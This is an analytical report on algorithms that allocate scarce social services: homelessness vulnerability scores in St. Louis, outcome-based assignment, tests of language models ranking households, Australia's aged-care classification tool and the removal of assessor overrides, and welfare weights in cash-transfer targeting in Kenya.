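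In the St. Louis records, the VI-SPDAT score only partly predicted who got intensive housing. Among single adults, a randomly chosen household that got it had a higher score than a randomly chosen one that did not 69 per cent of the time. The figure was 53 per cent among families and 51 per cent among young people, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. Placement also depends on caseworkers' discretion and on whether a suitable home is empty.

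In 2019 the consultancy C4 Innovations analysed assessments from communities in Oregon, Virginia and Washington State and found that people of colour scored lower on average than White people. Eleven of the 16 subscales favoured vulnerabilities that White people were more likely to report. Without a separate measure of need, this does not show that people of colour are systematically under-served. But the questionnaire could plausibly understate their needs, because several questions depend on diagnoses or contact with hospitals, and people with poor access to care have fewer of both.

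### Hidden facts and learned answers

The questionnaire relies on people to report their own needs, and many of its questions are about things that are shameful or dangerous to admit. The St. Louis versions ask about self-harm, time in jail and selling prescribed painkillers. Young people have to say whether they used marijuana before age 12. A mother may well fear losing her children if she answers honestly about drugs.

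A woman who sleeps outdoors, has been homeless for two years, has been attacked, and became homeless because of abuse would score four points. If she also had a heart condition, depression and a heroin problem, she would get one point for each and another for having all three kinds of illness at once. Her total of 8 would qualify her for consideration for permanent supportive housing. If she did not mention heroin, she would lose the point for drug use and the point for the combination, and her score would drop to 6, which is in the range for rapid rehousing.

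Concealing troubles lowers a client's score, and coaching raises it. A caseworker who knows the scoring can tell clients which troubles to mention, and clients can tell one another. This changes the order of the list because people hide or exaggerate to different degrees. Some are more wary than others, and some have better-informed caseworkers.

### What communities use instead

In December 2020 OrgCode announced it would phase out support for the VI-SPDAT. The company had designed it for quick triage, but many communities were treating it as the whole assessment, and criticism of its racial effects was growing. Los Angeles worked with university researchers, frontline staff and people who had been homeless to develop a successor, the Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool. St. Louis has also used a 25-question score of medical frailty. It was worse than the VI-SPDAT at predicting which single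 adults got intensive housing, but slightly better at predicting which young people did.

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, replaced the interview with records. Since 2020 its Allegheny Housing Assessment has predicted whether a person who stays homeless will, within a year, go to jail, enter hospital for mental illness or visit an emergency room at least four times. Using records prevents people from raising their scores by exaggerating their answers. But, as with predicted spending, a sick person who gets little care may be scored as low risk.

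### Assigning services by predicted return

All these tools rank people by how badly off they are or will be. Kube, Das and Fowler (2023), in *Fair and Efficient Allocation of Scarce Resources Based on Predicted Outcomes*, instead asked which service would do most to keep each household from needing help again. They had records of 13,940 households that entered the homeless system of a large American metropolitan area from 2007 and left it before the end of 2012. Each had received one of four services: prevention (short-term help for people about to lose their homes), emergency shelter, rapid rehousing, or transitional housing (up to two years' accommodation with a caseworker). At the time, providers served eligible households in order of arrival.

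A household counted as returning if it asked for help within two years of leaving. Of the 3,987 households that returned, 1,921 had called the hotline but had not received another place by the end of the two years. Federal evaluations focus on whether households use services again, so they would have missed nearly half of these returns, and a city could improve its measured results by turning people away.

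The researchers used Bayesian additive regression trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees, to estimate the probability pᵢⱼ that household i would return after service j. For each week, a program then chose the assignment that made

Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼxᵢⱼ

as small as possible, where xᵢⱼ is 1 if household i gets service j and 0 otherwise. Every household had to get exactly one service, and no service could take more households than it had really taken that week.

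Suppose there is one prevention place and one shelter place. Household A has a 20 per cent chance of returning after prevention and 30 per cent after shelter. Household B has a 25 per cent chance after prevention and 45 per cent after shelter. If A arrives first and takes the prevention place, B goes to the shelter and the expected number of returns is 0.20 + 0.45 = 0.65. Swapping them lowers it to 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55, but raises A's chance of returning by ten percentage points.

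The same thing happened on a larger scale when the researchers reassigned 10,043 households over 166 weeks. They also tried a version in which no household's risk could rise by more than five points.

| | Actual services | Best assignment | Best assignment with the five-point limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted returns | 2,855 | 2,611 | 2,644 |
| Households with a lower risk than before (%) | – | 35 | 26 |
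| Households with the same service (%) | – | 44 | 57 |
| Households with a higher risk than before (%) | – | 21 | 17 |

Kube and colleagues report an overall gain of 5.57 per cent by comparing 2,611 predicted returns with the 2,765 that occurred. Using predictions for both allocations gives 244 fewer returns, or 8.5 per cent. The five-point limit, which protects individual households from large losses, reduces that gain by only 33 returns.

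Either figure may be too high, because a program that picks the lowest predicted risks also picks some that are low only because the model is wrong, as Goodhart's law would suggest. Caseworkers also did not assign services at random, and the model cannot fully correct for what they knew but did not record.

The households that gained were more likely to be homeless already, to report a disability, to have called the hotline often and to have waited longer. This is the reverse of what one might expect from a program set only to reduce returns. Those that lost were more likely to be calling for the first time, to be still living in their own or rented homes and to have children. The program made room in prevention by moving some households to shelters.

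The objective makes that move look better than it is, because it counts a later request for help but not the homelessness a household suffers now. A family that loses its flat, spends a month in a shelter and never asks for help again counts as a success, although prevention might have kept it at home. A city that also cared about the first loss of a home would have to include it in the objective.

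More places in these four services would not have prevented most returns, according to the model. It predicts that 25 per cent of households in the full dataset would still have returned if each had received the service that suited it best, with no limit on places, compared with the 28.6 per cent that did return. However, the analysis left out permanent supportive housing, which few first-time entrants received.

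### A strict ranking or a share for each group

When places are few, it also matters whether an office works strictly down its list. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares two rules. Under strict ranking, the office serves everyone in the top category before anyone in the next, and chooses at random within the category where places run out. Under weighted shares, each category gets a fixed share of the places.

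Strict ranking can give groups very unequal chances of getting a place even if nobody discriminates within a category. In a hypothetical population of 1,000, 100 people are high-priority and 900 are low-priority. Group R has 200 members, 50 of them high-priority, and group S has 800, also with 50. With 50 places, half the high-priority people get one, which is 12.5 per cent of group R and 3.1 per cent of group S. With 550 places, all the high-priority people and half the low-priority people get one, which is 62.5 per cent of R and 53.1 per cent of S. The gap is 9.4 percentage points both times, but members of R are four times as likely as members of S to get a place when there are 50, and only 1.2 times as likely when there are 550.

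Moon and Guha applied the two rules to the shelter population of a large North American city in October 2024, giving families priority over single adults. They assumed there was permanent housing for 468 people, or 5 per cent of the population. Under strict ranking, 5.5 per cent of refugees and 4.4 per cent of other people would get a place. An official would see a gap of about one percentage point, while a person who is not a refugee would see that refugees had a 26 per cent better chance. Reserving 70 per cent of places for families and 30 per cent for single adults cut this relative gap to 13 per cent.

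Both rules house at most 468 people. The gap doesn't show that needier people missed out, because refugees did better only by being more often in families. Reserving places for single adults leaves more need unmet if families really do need housing more. That increase is smaller if the categories come from an unreliable questionnaire, since some people in the lower category belong in the higher one. Adding places may then matter more than improving measurement, as in the earlier comparison of capacity with prediction.

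### Language models as rankers

In 2025, Pokharel and colleagues used the St. Louis records to test whether a large language model could read a household's answers and judge its vulnerability as a caseworker would. Because the records were confidential, they used only small models that could run on their own computers, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and a DeepSeek model with 7 billion. Both were already weak for the time and are far behind the models of late 2026.

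The researchers showed a model two households at a time and asked which should get the more intensive service. They did this for about 40 per cent of all possible pairs and combined the answers into a ranking. They then repeated the procedure. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| Households | Llama, first run against second | DeepSeek, first run against second | Models against VI-SPDAT |
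|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 0.25 | 0.48 | −0.19 to 0.12 |
| Families | 0.13 | 0.28 | −0.20 to 0.22 |
| Young people | 0.20 | 0.03 | −0.16 to 0.06 |

Disagreement between two runs is a serious problem, because a family's place in the queue would depend on which run the office used. Disagreement with the VI-SPDAT is less serious, given the doubts about that score. The answers that most influenced the rankings also changed from run to run, and they included refusals to answer a question.

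A separate experiment used ten pairs of household profiles that were already public, so it could include larger models such as GPT-4. When the models saw only each household's predicted risk of returning to homelessness, seven of the eight tended to give the intensive service to the lower-risk household. Only GPT-3.5 favoured the higher-risk household, as American policy does. An agency that asks a model to prioritise households without defining priority may therefore get the opposite of its mandate. Lay people given the same task in an earlier study were also split over which household to favour.

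The same group examined consistency more closely in 2026. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, looked for circular judgments, in which a model puts A before B, B before C, and C before A. Their measure is

ζ = 1 − T/Tₘₐₓ,

where T is the number of circular trios and Tₘₐₓ the largest number possible. Thirty households form 4,060 trios, of which at most 1,120 can be circular. A model with 112 circular trios would score 0.9, while one that tossed a coin for each pair would average about 0.09.

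A model can make few circular judgments and still produce a different order each time, so the researchers also measured agreement between runs. They tested three small models on the St. Louis data and on emergency-room patients. Llama had the fewest circular judgments in all four datasets. Qwen's rankings agreed most between runs in all four, but it had the most circular judgments in three. An agency's choice of model would therefore depend on which kind of consistency it checked.

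A ranking could pass both checks and still be unfair. A model that always put men before women, and then sorted each sex by age, would make no circular judgments and would give the same list every time. Larger models may well be more consistent, but an agency would still need evidence about who is harmed while waiting.

### One scale, read differently in Catalonia

Human assessors can disagree too, even when they use the same scale. Social workers in Catalonia have tried out the Self-Sufficiency Matrix, which scores how well a person copes in 13 areas of life. The regional government adapted it from Dutch and American versions, partly to reduce differences between social workers and to make municipalities comparable. Researchers from Girona and Surrey studied it for AI FORA, the international project behind the book by Ahrweiler and Gilbert.

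In May 2023, social workers and other participants played a game in which they shared a limited budget among imaginary applicants. In the early rounds they reached substantially different decisions about identical profiles, despite having a shared form. Some social workers also routinely used criteria that the matrix leaves out, and the group debated whether to add them or change their practice to fit the matrix. They agreed that agencies needed a common way of reading the scale, which training on example cases might provide.

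The game scored each applicant from 1 to 5 in six areas, covering income, housing, work and training, mental health, physical health and number of dependants. Higher scores meant greater need, and totals ranged from 6 to 30. Applicants whom the social workers approved got help in order of total need, each at a cost equal to their total, until the money ran out. Help lowered the score in one area by a point. Without help, the score rose by a point in one area and in every area already at 4 or more. Scores also changed slightly at random.

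The modellers separated "need" from "critical need" to capture what happens to people who go without help. An applicant whose total passes a threshold becomes critically needy and reduces the next round's budget, so neglecting the worst-off leaves less for everyone later.

Under these rules, the worst-off applicants also gain the most from help, so the game leaves out the conflict between prioritizing them and prioritizing those who benefit most. An applicant with a 4 in all six areas has a total of 24, which falls to 23 with help and rises to 30 without it, so spending 24 units makes a difference of seven points. An applicant with a 3 in every area ends at 17 with help and 19 without it, so spending 18 units makes a difference of two. But in the American hotline data, some of the largest benefits might come from keeping a family in a home it has not yet lost, and the game provides no evidence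 of which pattern holds in Girona.

The participants proposed changes to the rules and voted on them. In the researchers' example, eight of 12 applicants got worse in a round under the old rules, and all 12 improved in a round under the new ones. The two rounds started from different scores, which makes them hard to compare. Applicants also generally improve only if they get help, so nearly all of them were served in the round under the new rules. The example is therefore little evidence of how well those rules would choose if most applicants had to go without.

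The team then applied the new rules to an artificial population and trained a neural network on the resulting decisions. Of the AI FORA studies in Spain, Estonia and Germany, only the Spanish one reached this stage. Training on agreed rules avoids copying the biases in old case files. However, the network can at best approximate rules that an ordinary program could apply exactly, and a social worker can read a rule more easily than a network. The Girona researchers worked mostly with frontline social workers and officials, so the rules and the network reflect those professionals' standard of need, and applicants had little say in it.

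## Home care in Australia: an algorithm that sets the level of support

Since 1 November 2025, under a programme called Support at Home, software has turned Australian aged-care assessors' answers about an older person into a level of funding for care at home. The law forbids assessors to choose a different level, whereas the social workers in Girona could vote to change a rule they disagreed with. The programme aims to help people continue living independently as they age, according to *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026), a submission to the Australian Senate from the Inspector-General of Aged Care, who oversees the system. The need it is meant to meet is therefore whatever help a person requires to stay safely at home.

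### From an interview to a budget

An assessor visits or telephones the older person and enters their answers in a digital form, the Integrated Assessment Tool. The form includes 11 clinically validated scales for such things as mobility, memory, depression and incontinence, and the assessor uses those that seem relevant. The assessment can take three hours for someone with complex needs. According to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, officials told a Senate hearing that assessors do about 24 per cent of assessments by phone. They also confirmed that the algorithm does not use anything written in the free-text boxes, although these notes help the assessor draw up a support plan afterwards.

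Papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law describe what the algorithm takes into account:

1. what the person can do, such as washing and dressing;
2. how well the person's needs are already being met;
3. "compounding factors" that make the case more complex than others with the same abilities and the same help.

The result is one of eight levels of continuing support, a place in the entry-level Commonwealth Home Support Program, or no support. Each level has a fixed budget. MD Home Care's *Support at Home Classification 1* (2026) lists the lowest budget as 10,732 Australian dollars a year, a tenth of which goes to care management. Best Aged Care Australia (2026), a consumer guide, lists $21,966 for level 3, $29,696 for level 4, $39,697 for level 5, $48,114 for level 6 and $78,106 for level 8.

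A separate algorithm puts each person in a priority category, which determines how long they wait for funding. At the end of June 2026, the wait was up to a month for urgent priority, five to six months for medium and seven to eight months for standard, according to Aged Care Insite's *Aged care wait times fall as human override debate intensifies* (2026). Someone can therefore go without help because their support level is too low, their priority category is wrong, or there are too few places.

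### What outsiders can check

The published Aged Care Rules 2025 contain the criteria for a person's abilities and for the help they already have, but not the regression equations that handle the compounding factors. In an internal email of October 2025, an official wrote that independent experts could scrutinise the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". A year later the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, called the tool a "technological black box". Both descriptions are fair, because regression equations are easy to follow for anyone who has the coefficients, but outsiders did not have them.

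The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman welcomed this but could not yet tell whether outside experts could reproduce people's results. The Ombudsman also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the royal commission on Robodebt, a scheme that unlawfully demanded welfare repayments using automated income calculations. The recommendations called for plain-language explanations of automated decisions, a way to have them reviewed, public access to the rules and algorithms behind them, and a body to audit them.

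### How assessors lost the power to override

The tool came out of a widely supported reform. In February 2021 a royal commission on aged care recommended a single assessment process to replace two overlapping ones. The department had begun work on a prototype in 2020. In 2022 it ran a small trial, overseen by Flinders University, in which actors played older people and assessors could override the result. A three-month national trial followed in 2023, and on 1 July 2024 the tool replaced the old assessment form.

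Under guidance from May 2025, assessors could still accept or adjust the result, according to HelloCare (2025). But officials told the Senate hearing that the government had decided a year earlier, in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, to remove the override. The department released a revised manual on 31 October 2025, the day before the change took effect. It allows overrides only for residential care and short-term help, such as end-of-life care. Assessors may not move somebody from level 3 to level 4, and the department planned to monitor any who tried.

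Officials called delegates still sign each decision and are responsible for it, but they cannot change it. When Senator David Pocock asked what delegates were for, a departmental official replied that they check whether the assessor has filled in the tool properly and whether the answers describe the person accurately.

Opposition grew quickly. The Ombudsman announced an investigation in April 2026. On 2 July the Senate passed a bill to give assessors back their discretion. That day the aged care minister, Sam Rae, announced an escalation pathway that would let assessment organisations refer cases to the head of the department. The Inspector-General thought this fell well short of a human override. On 26 October the Ombudsman reported that the department had administered the system unreasonably, and recommended a law allowing delegates to substitute their own decision when a result is clinically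 inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department only noted the recommendation.

In late November, Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026) reported that a parliamentary committee had also recommended letting clinicians override the algorithm. For now the algorithm's level stands, but the government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. An independent review of both algorithms is due to report in the first half of that year.

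### Requests for review

Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that people had requested 989 reviews since November 2025, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25. The new total covers only about seven months, so the monthly rate had risen roughly tenfold.

By early June the department had finalised 606 of these requests. It had changed 132 decisions and upheld 92. People had withdrawn another 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing. The published breakdown does not account for the other 65. The department therefore changed the decision in 22 per cent of all finalised requests, or 59 per cent of those in which it is known to have either changed or upheld the decision. At the earlier Senate hearing, officials had reported 24 changes among 181 finalised requests, or 13 per cent.

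None of these figures is an error rate. The department completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, and if it kept up that pace, fewer than one person in a hundred asked for a review. People with generous budgets have no reason to ask, and some people whose budgets are too small will be too ill or confused to do so. A changed decision may also mean only that the assessor entered a wrong answer. If reviewers have to apply the same rules, they can correct the answers but not a rule that gives too little to everyone with the same answers.

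Home care providers see some of the people who do not complain. The manager of Flexi Care, a Queensland provider, said that 37 per cent of its requests to move clients to a higher level now failed, whereas virtually none had failed before November 2025 (The Weekly Source, 2026). Providers earn more when their clients have larger budgets, and the earlier approval rate of almost 100 per cent suggests that the old system may have been lax. But the change was abrupt, and clients' needs are unlikely to have fallen at the same time.

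### People who can wash but cannot be left alone

The Inspector-General's most specific criticism is that the algorithm uses physical function early, so people who are physically able to shower and dress themselves may be directed towards a low level of support before it factors in dementia. Some of them cannot do these tasks safely without supervision.

Suppose, with invented cut-offs, that people who can manage most physical tasks are limited to levels 1 to 3, and that compounding factors only decide which of the three they get. A woman with arthritis who cannot dress herself is not in this group and is placed at level 5. A man with dementia who can dress himself, but leaves the gas on and wanders at night, cannot get more than level 3. If he needs as much paid help as she does, he gets $17,731 a year too little. Improving the equations for compounding factors would not help him, because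 they are used only after his level has been capped at 3.

If this happened regularly, it would be systematic under-service, because dementia is a trait that an observer could name in advance. The Inspector-General relies on media coverage and what older people, families and providers have told her office, so her account shows that the fault is plausible but not how common it is. She also says some people received so much less support than they needed that they felt they had to move into residential care.

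A better-documented weakness of the priority algorithm is that a score based on present abilities will tend to understate the urgency of fast-moving illnesses. Motor neurone disease, for example, can take a person from walking to complete dependence within months. MND Australia's *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) said the system was harming people with the disease. In June 2026 the government created a separate priority pathway for them, but people with other fast-moving illnesses still depend on the general score.

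In individual cases, the harm is clearer than its cause. SBS News reported on John Wilson, who died in late April while waiting for funding that arrived three weeks later. His family had spent $2,000 on a ramp and the rental of a fall monitor. A higher level would not have helped him unless the money had also come sooner. In a petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, a woman writes that her partner, who has a brain tumour, went from level 3 of four under the old system to level 3 of eight under the new one. She says they can no longer afford the physiotherapy that keeps her partner walking. This looks like a problem with the level, although nobody outside the case can check it.

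### What the trials tested

When assessors asked how anyone could know that the algorithm was right, the department's prepared answer was that it was based on data from more than 22,000 assessments. The data came from the 2023 trial. The consultancy Taylor Fry had reviewed them for the department, and its conclusions were much more limited than that answer implies.

Taylor Fry considered whether the data were good enough to build a classification that would operate alongside funding decisions, possibly with a person still making the final choice. It did not review the modelling or examine whether the system would work well enough without that person. It advised that a system meant for funding should first run for a period without affecting anyone's funding.

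The data were also limited in areas that matter for the present dispute. Assessors had used the depression scale and the two incontinence scales for fewer than 3 per cent of the 22,002 people. Taylor Fry thought this was probably because few people met the criteria for using them. The gap in dementia screening is more worrying, because assessors seldom used the tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them to. The data on cognition may therefore be more limited than the total number of people suggests.

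The department told the Ombudsman that it had since used the 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 to change the algorithm, which may have filled some of these gaps. More records of the same kind would still not show whether people received enough care. The Ombudsman objected that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation, but did not test the clinical results either or estimate how often they were wrong.

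Aged Care Insite's *New aged care algorithm under investigation by ombudsman* raises another objection, that the scales' errors compound when the tool combines them. If each scale were right for 95 per cent of people and their errors were unrelated, all 11 would be right for only 57 per cent. But assessors rarely need all 11, and errors in opposite directions can cancel out in a combined score. The objection does not show that the combination is inaccurate, but it is a reason to test it, because validating each scale separately provides little evidence about how accurate they are together.

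### The case for taking the decision away from assessors

The department argues that the old system treated similar people differently depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, assessors approved 20 to 25 per cent of packages at the highest level nationally, but as many as 60 per cent in some jurisdictions. Differences in age and illness are unlikely to explain all of this variation. Rae said in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Melbourne Drive* (2026) that the rules have to be the same for everyone.

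Officials also point to about $4 billion that people in the old system had been given but had not spent. Pearls and Irritations' *Aged care assessments need experts not algorithms* puts the figure at $4.2 billion, or around $14,000 a person. That is a serious waste in a system with a long queue, and it suggests that some packages were too large. But some people may have left money unspent because they were saving for a crisis or lived where no provider had staff to send.

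These are good arguments for limiting discretion, but they concern consistency, and a system can be consistently wrong. Suppose 100 people all need level 5. Human assessors put 25 of them at level 4, 50 at level 5 and 25 at level 6, while an algorithm puts all 100 at level 4. The algorithm is consistent, but it leaves each person $10,001 a year short. Its decisions also cost 24 per cent less than the assessors' decisions, and a finance ministry could easily mistake that saving for better targeting.

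The algorithm also doesn't remove all differences between assessors. They still decide which scales to use and how to record what they see, and may do so differently over the phone than in the person's home. An assessor who knows which answers lead to a higher level can also get around the ban on overrides by recording those answers, as caseworkers do with the questionnaires used in American homeless services. If that becomes common, the people whose assessors are most willing to do this will again get the most money, and the records will no longer show where an assessor disagreed with the result.

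### Experts' ratings, the budget and need

The algorithm learned from experts' judgments of older people's cases, according to Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire*. If the department fitted its regression equations in the usual way, they work like a proxy means test, with an expert's opinion in place of measured consumption. In that case, the equations optimise agreement with past ratings. They reflect need only as accurately as the experts judged it, and only as far as the recorded answers allow. If the experts had in mind the packages then on offer, the equations will also reflect some of the old system's limits.

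Open Forum argues that no study has examined whether the levels predict the services people require, and that the funding may be systematically lower than experts would set. According to the Inspector-General, a needs-based assessment would work out what help a person requires, which services would provide it and what they cost. The algorithm instead sets a budget directly from the person's characteristics, and people then have to fit their care to that budget.

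The budget affects support through the amount attached to each level, the cut-offs between levels and the number of places. There is no evidence that the equations contain a spending limit, although the department did list budget costings among the uses of the trial data, and the government removed the override as part of its budget decisions. The Inspector-General concludes that several features of the programme ration care, whatever their purpose. The tool is therefore best described as copying past expert ratings, within limits that ministers set for financial reasons.

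Correcting a level that is too low would therefore take money from someone else unless total funding grew. Moving a person from level 3 to level 5 costs about four-fifths as much as a new place at level 3. At the end of March 2026, 100,191 people had passed their assessment and were waiting for a continuing place, and another 98,606 referrals for assessment were outstanding. The median time from application to the start of continuing services was 347 days. When places are short, the government also temporarily gives some people only 60 per cent of their full budget. A person at level 5 then gets $23,818, slightly more than the full budget for level 3, so a shortage of places can reduce a person's budget by nearly as much as being placed two levels too low.

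The Inspector-General disputes that the total is fixed. Residential care costs taxpayers about $123,000 a person each year, compared with about $30,000 for support at home, so a person who deteriorates for lack of help can cost far more. The comparison exaggerates the possible saving, because people in residential care are frailer on average and many would need it anyway. Even so, raising a group of people from level 3 to level 5 would pay for itself if it kept about one in five of them out of residential care during the year.

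### How to find out who is right

The dispute has lasted a year, and nobody has compared the algorithm's levels with independent clinicians' judgments, which could settle most of it. The department could ask clinicians who had not seen the algorithm's results to visit a random sample of 1,000 newly assessed people and list the services each one needs. The cost of those services would give a level to compare with the algorithm's. If the gaps between the two typically varied by one and a half levels, the sample would show the average gap to within about a tenth of a level.

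The analysis should also compare groups at the same level, because an average could hide differences between them. If people with dementia at level 3 need more costly services than other people at level 3, the algorithm is under-serving them, just as the American health score under-served Black patients who were sicker than White patients with equal scores. Clinicians also disagree with one another, so two of them should independently visit and assess some of the same people to show how much inconsistency the algorithm removes.

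A cheaper check would use the existing software, which already prompts assessors for a reason when they override a result. Before running the algorithm, assessors could record the level they thought was right, without any power to impose it. Officials could not tell the Senate how often delegates had challenged a result. A few months of these records would show where assessors and the algorithm disagree most often. Deaths, hospital admissions and moves to residential care at each level would then help to show which had been more accurate.

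### Arkansas and Australia's disability scheme

The American state of Arkansas had a similar dispute a decade earlier. Nurses had used their judgment to decide how many hours of home care a disabled or elderly person should get under the state's Medicaid programme, which pays for care for people on low incomes. From 2016 an algorithm sorted people into groups by their answers to an assessment, and each group got a set number of hours. Many people lost hours they had relied on for years. Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not improved.

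Legal Aid of Arkansas sued on behalf of people whose hours the state had cut. The litigation exposed software errors that no individual could have found by appealing against their own hours. One error, in how the software handled cerebral palsy, had given hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the system, and in 2018 a trial judge struck down the rule behind it. The courts objected mainly that the state had not properly told the public about the change before making it. They did not decide how many hours anyone needed, and the state later introduced a different algorithm.

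Australia plans to extend computer-generated budgets to disabled people. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* describes the move towards software that produces a budget after a needs assessment in the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for support for people with permanent disabilities. The scheme is also under heavy pressure to spend less. SBS News' *NDIS reforms set to become law* (2026) reported in August that the government forecast savings of $37.8 billion over four years from its wider reforms, which critics said would cause harm.

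That forecast does not show how the software will set budgets, but it makes it important to measure how much support people need before adjusting the software to meet a savings target. If officials adjust it first, a low budget could reflect either the target or a real judgment about need, and participants could not tell which. Taylor Fry's advice on aged care would help here too. Officials would run the software alongside human planners for a time and compare the two sets of budgets before the software's budgets take effect.

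## Cash transfers in Mexico and Kenya: the preferences behind who gets paid

Any rule for allocating home care implies a judgment about how much more an hour of help matters to a very frail person than to a fitter one, though cut-offs and regression equations can obscure it. Economists who study cash transfers express such judgments as welfare weights. A household's welfare weight is the value a planner (their name for whoever chooses the recipients) puts on an extra dollar for that household, compared with an extra dollar for another. The planner multiplies each household's weight by its predicted gain from the transfer, ranks households by the product and pays them in that order until the money runs out.

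### Two households and one payment

Suppose there is money to pay only one of two households. Household A consumes 1 unit and would gain 0.5 from the payment. Household B consumes 2 units and would gain 0.8, perhaps because it has a shop to invest in. A common formula weights each household's gain by its consumption raised to the power −r, where a higher r means a stronger preference for the poor. A's weight is then always 1, and B's is 2^(−r).

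| r | A's weight × gain | B's weight × gain | Who gets the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | B |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.57 | B |
| 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Either |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | A |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 | A |

The choice switches where 0.8 × 2^(−r) = 0.5, which gives r = log 1.6 / log 2, or about 0.68. At that point the planner values one unit for A as much as 1.6 units for B. When r is 1, a 10 per cent rise in consumption counts the same for a poor household as for a rich one.

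The formula slightly overvalues A's gain, because A becomes less poor as it receives the money, so the last part of the gain should count for less than the first. Correcting for this in both households moves the switching point to about 0.72.

Two planners can therefore agree on every fact about A and B and still pay different households. A programme that ranks people by poverty alone, as proxy means tests do, doesn't weigh their gains against their poverty. It produces the same list as a programme that does if everyone gains the same amount, or if the planner cares so much about poverty that differences in gains hardly matter.

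### Who gained most in Kenya

In *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022) tested whether the poorest households gain the most from cash, using a trial by the charity GiveDirectly in 653 villages in Siaya County, western Kenya. Households with thatched roofs qualified, and these made up between 35 and 40 per cent of all households. In randomly chosen villages, each qualifying household received about $1,000, equal to three-quarters of an average household's yearly spending, in three instalments over eight months. Interviewers returned between nine and 31 months after the payments were due to start, and the analysis covers 4,749 qualifying households.

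Nobody can observe the same household both with and without the money, so the researchers had to predict each household's gain. They used 16 traits recorded before the trial, such as household size, livestock and widowhood, which are the kind of facts a proxy means test uses. Their method, generalized random forests, builds many decision trees that divide households by these traits to find groups in which the difference between paid and unpaid villages is unusually large or small. They split the data into five parts and predicted the gains in each part from the other four, so no household's own result affected its prediction. They repeated this with 150 different splits and averaged the results.

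A similar model predicted how poor each household would be without the money. The researchers then compared the poorest half of households with the half that had the largest predicted gains, forming the two groups separately for each outcome. The table gives the measured results for these groups, in dollars adjusted for purchasing power.

| Outcome | Poorest half | Most-helped half |
|---|---|---|
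| Consumption per person without the transfer | 503 | 911 |
| Household's gain in consumption | 247 | 405 |
| Assets per person without the transfer | 53 | 336 |
| Household's gain in assets | 154 | 188 |
| Income per person without the transfer | 170 | 323 |
| Household's gain in income | 79 | 94 |

If poverty were unrelated to gains, about 50 per cent of the poorest half would also be in the half that gained most. The actual overlap was 26 per cent when gains were measured by consumption or by assets, and 45 per cent when they were measured by income. A charity that paid the half with the largest consumption gains would therefore leave out about three-quarters of the poorest half.

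Household size best predicted both poverty and gains. Larger households were better off per person and gained more, perhaps because they could spare someone to try a risky business. The poorest households were more likely to have a young or elderly head. The households that gained most were more likely to have been refused a loan in the past year, which suggests that some had good uses for money but could not borrow it.

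The evidence for a trade-off is much stronger for consumption than for the other outcomes. A test rejected the hypothesis that every household's consumption rose by the same amount, but similar tests for assets and income did not. Even for consumption, the researchers' preferred 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap between the two halves runs from −31 to 268 dollars, so the poorest may have gained just as much. The two halves gained equally on an index of food security. In Premand and Schnitzer's trial in Niger, poorer recipients seemed to gain at least as much as others.

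### How strong a preference for the poor

Haushofer and colleagues examined when a planner should pay the poorest half instead of the half who would benefit most. They used weights of the form e^(−αc), where c is consumption, assets or income per person and a higher α favours the poor more. As they increased α, the poorest half became the better choice at a value between 0.010 and 0.012, depending on the outcome. An earlier laboratory study in Nairobi estimated an average α of about 0.001 from people's choices about their own money. Someone with an α of 0.010 to 0.012 would value a coin toss for $100 or nothing at only $36 to $38.

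The researchers also let the planner choose any half of the households instead of one of those two groups. Even with an α of 0.015, which is above the switching point, 64 per cent of the places in the best list for consumption went to households outside the poorest half. In the published version of the paper, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) conclude that choosing people by deprivation alone is unattractive unless the planner's preferences are "extremely redistributive".

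The averages in the table suggest that a milder preference might be enough to favour the poorest half. For consumption, the poorest half becomes the better choice once a dollar for them counts 1.64 times (405/247) as much as a dollar for the most-helped half. With weights equal to consumption raised to the power −r, that happens when r is about 0.83. The function that Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues used in their simulation of Ethiopian cash transfers corresponds to an r of about 3, which would favour the poorest half by a wide margin. This check does not refute the result of Haushofer and colleagues, because it treats everybody in a group as average, whereas they compared individual households. But a ministry should repeat the calculation with its own weights before it stops using poverty to decide who gets paid.

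A program that selects households by predicted gain should be careful about how it makes those predictions. When ordinary regression replaced random forests, the households selected for a mildly redistributive planner had a predicted average gain of $816 but an actual one of $354. Selecting on predicted gains tends to favor households whose gains are overestimated, which is the selection error behind Goodhart's law. The group selected with random forests gained an average of $443, more than the $325 predicted.

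If need means poverty, ranking people by how much they gain would repeatedly under-serve the same groups. Haushofer and colleagues found that widows' households and those with few working-age adults gained less from the cash, and they warn that paying those who gain most could deepen existing inequalities. A widow may gain less because she cannot get credit or hire help, and those obstacles may also be why she is poor. The researchers suggest that such households might need support for longer, or other help alongside the cash.

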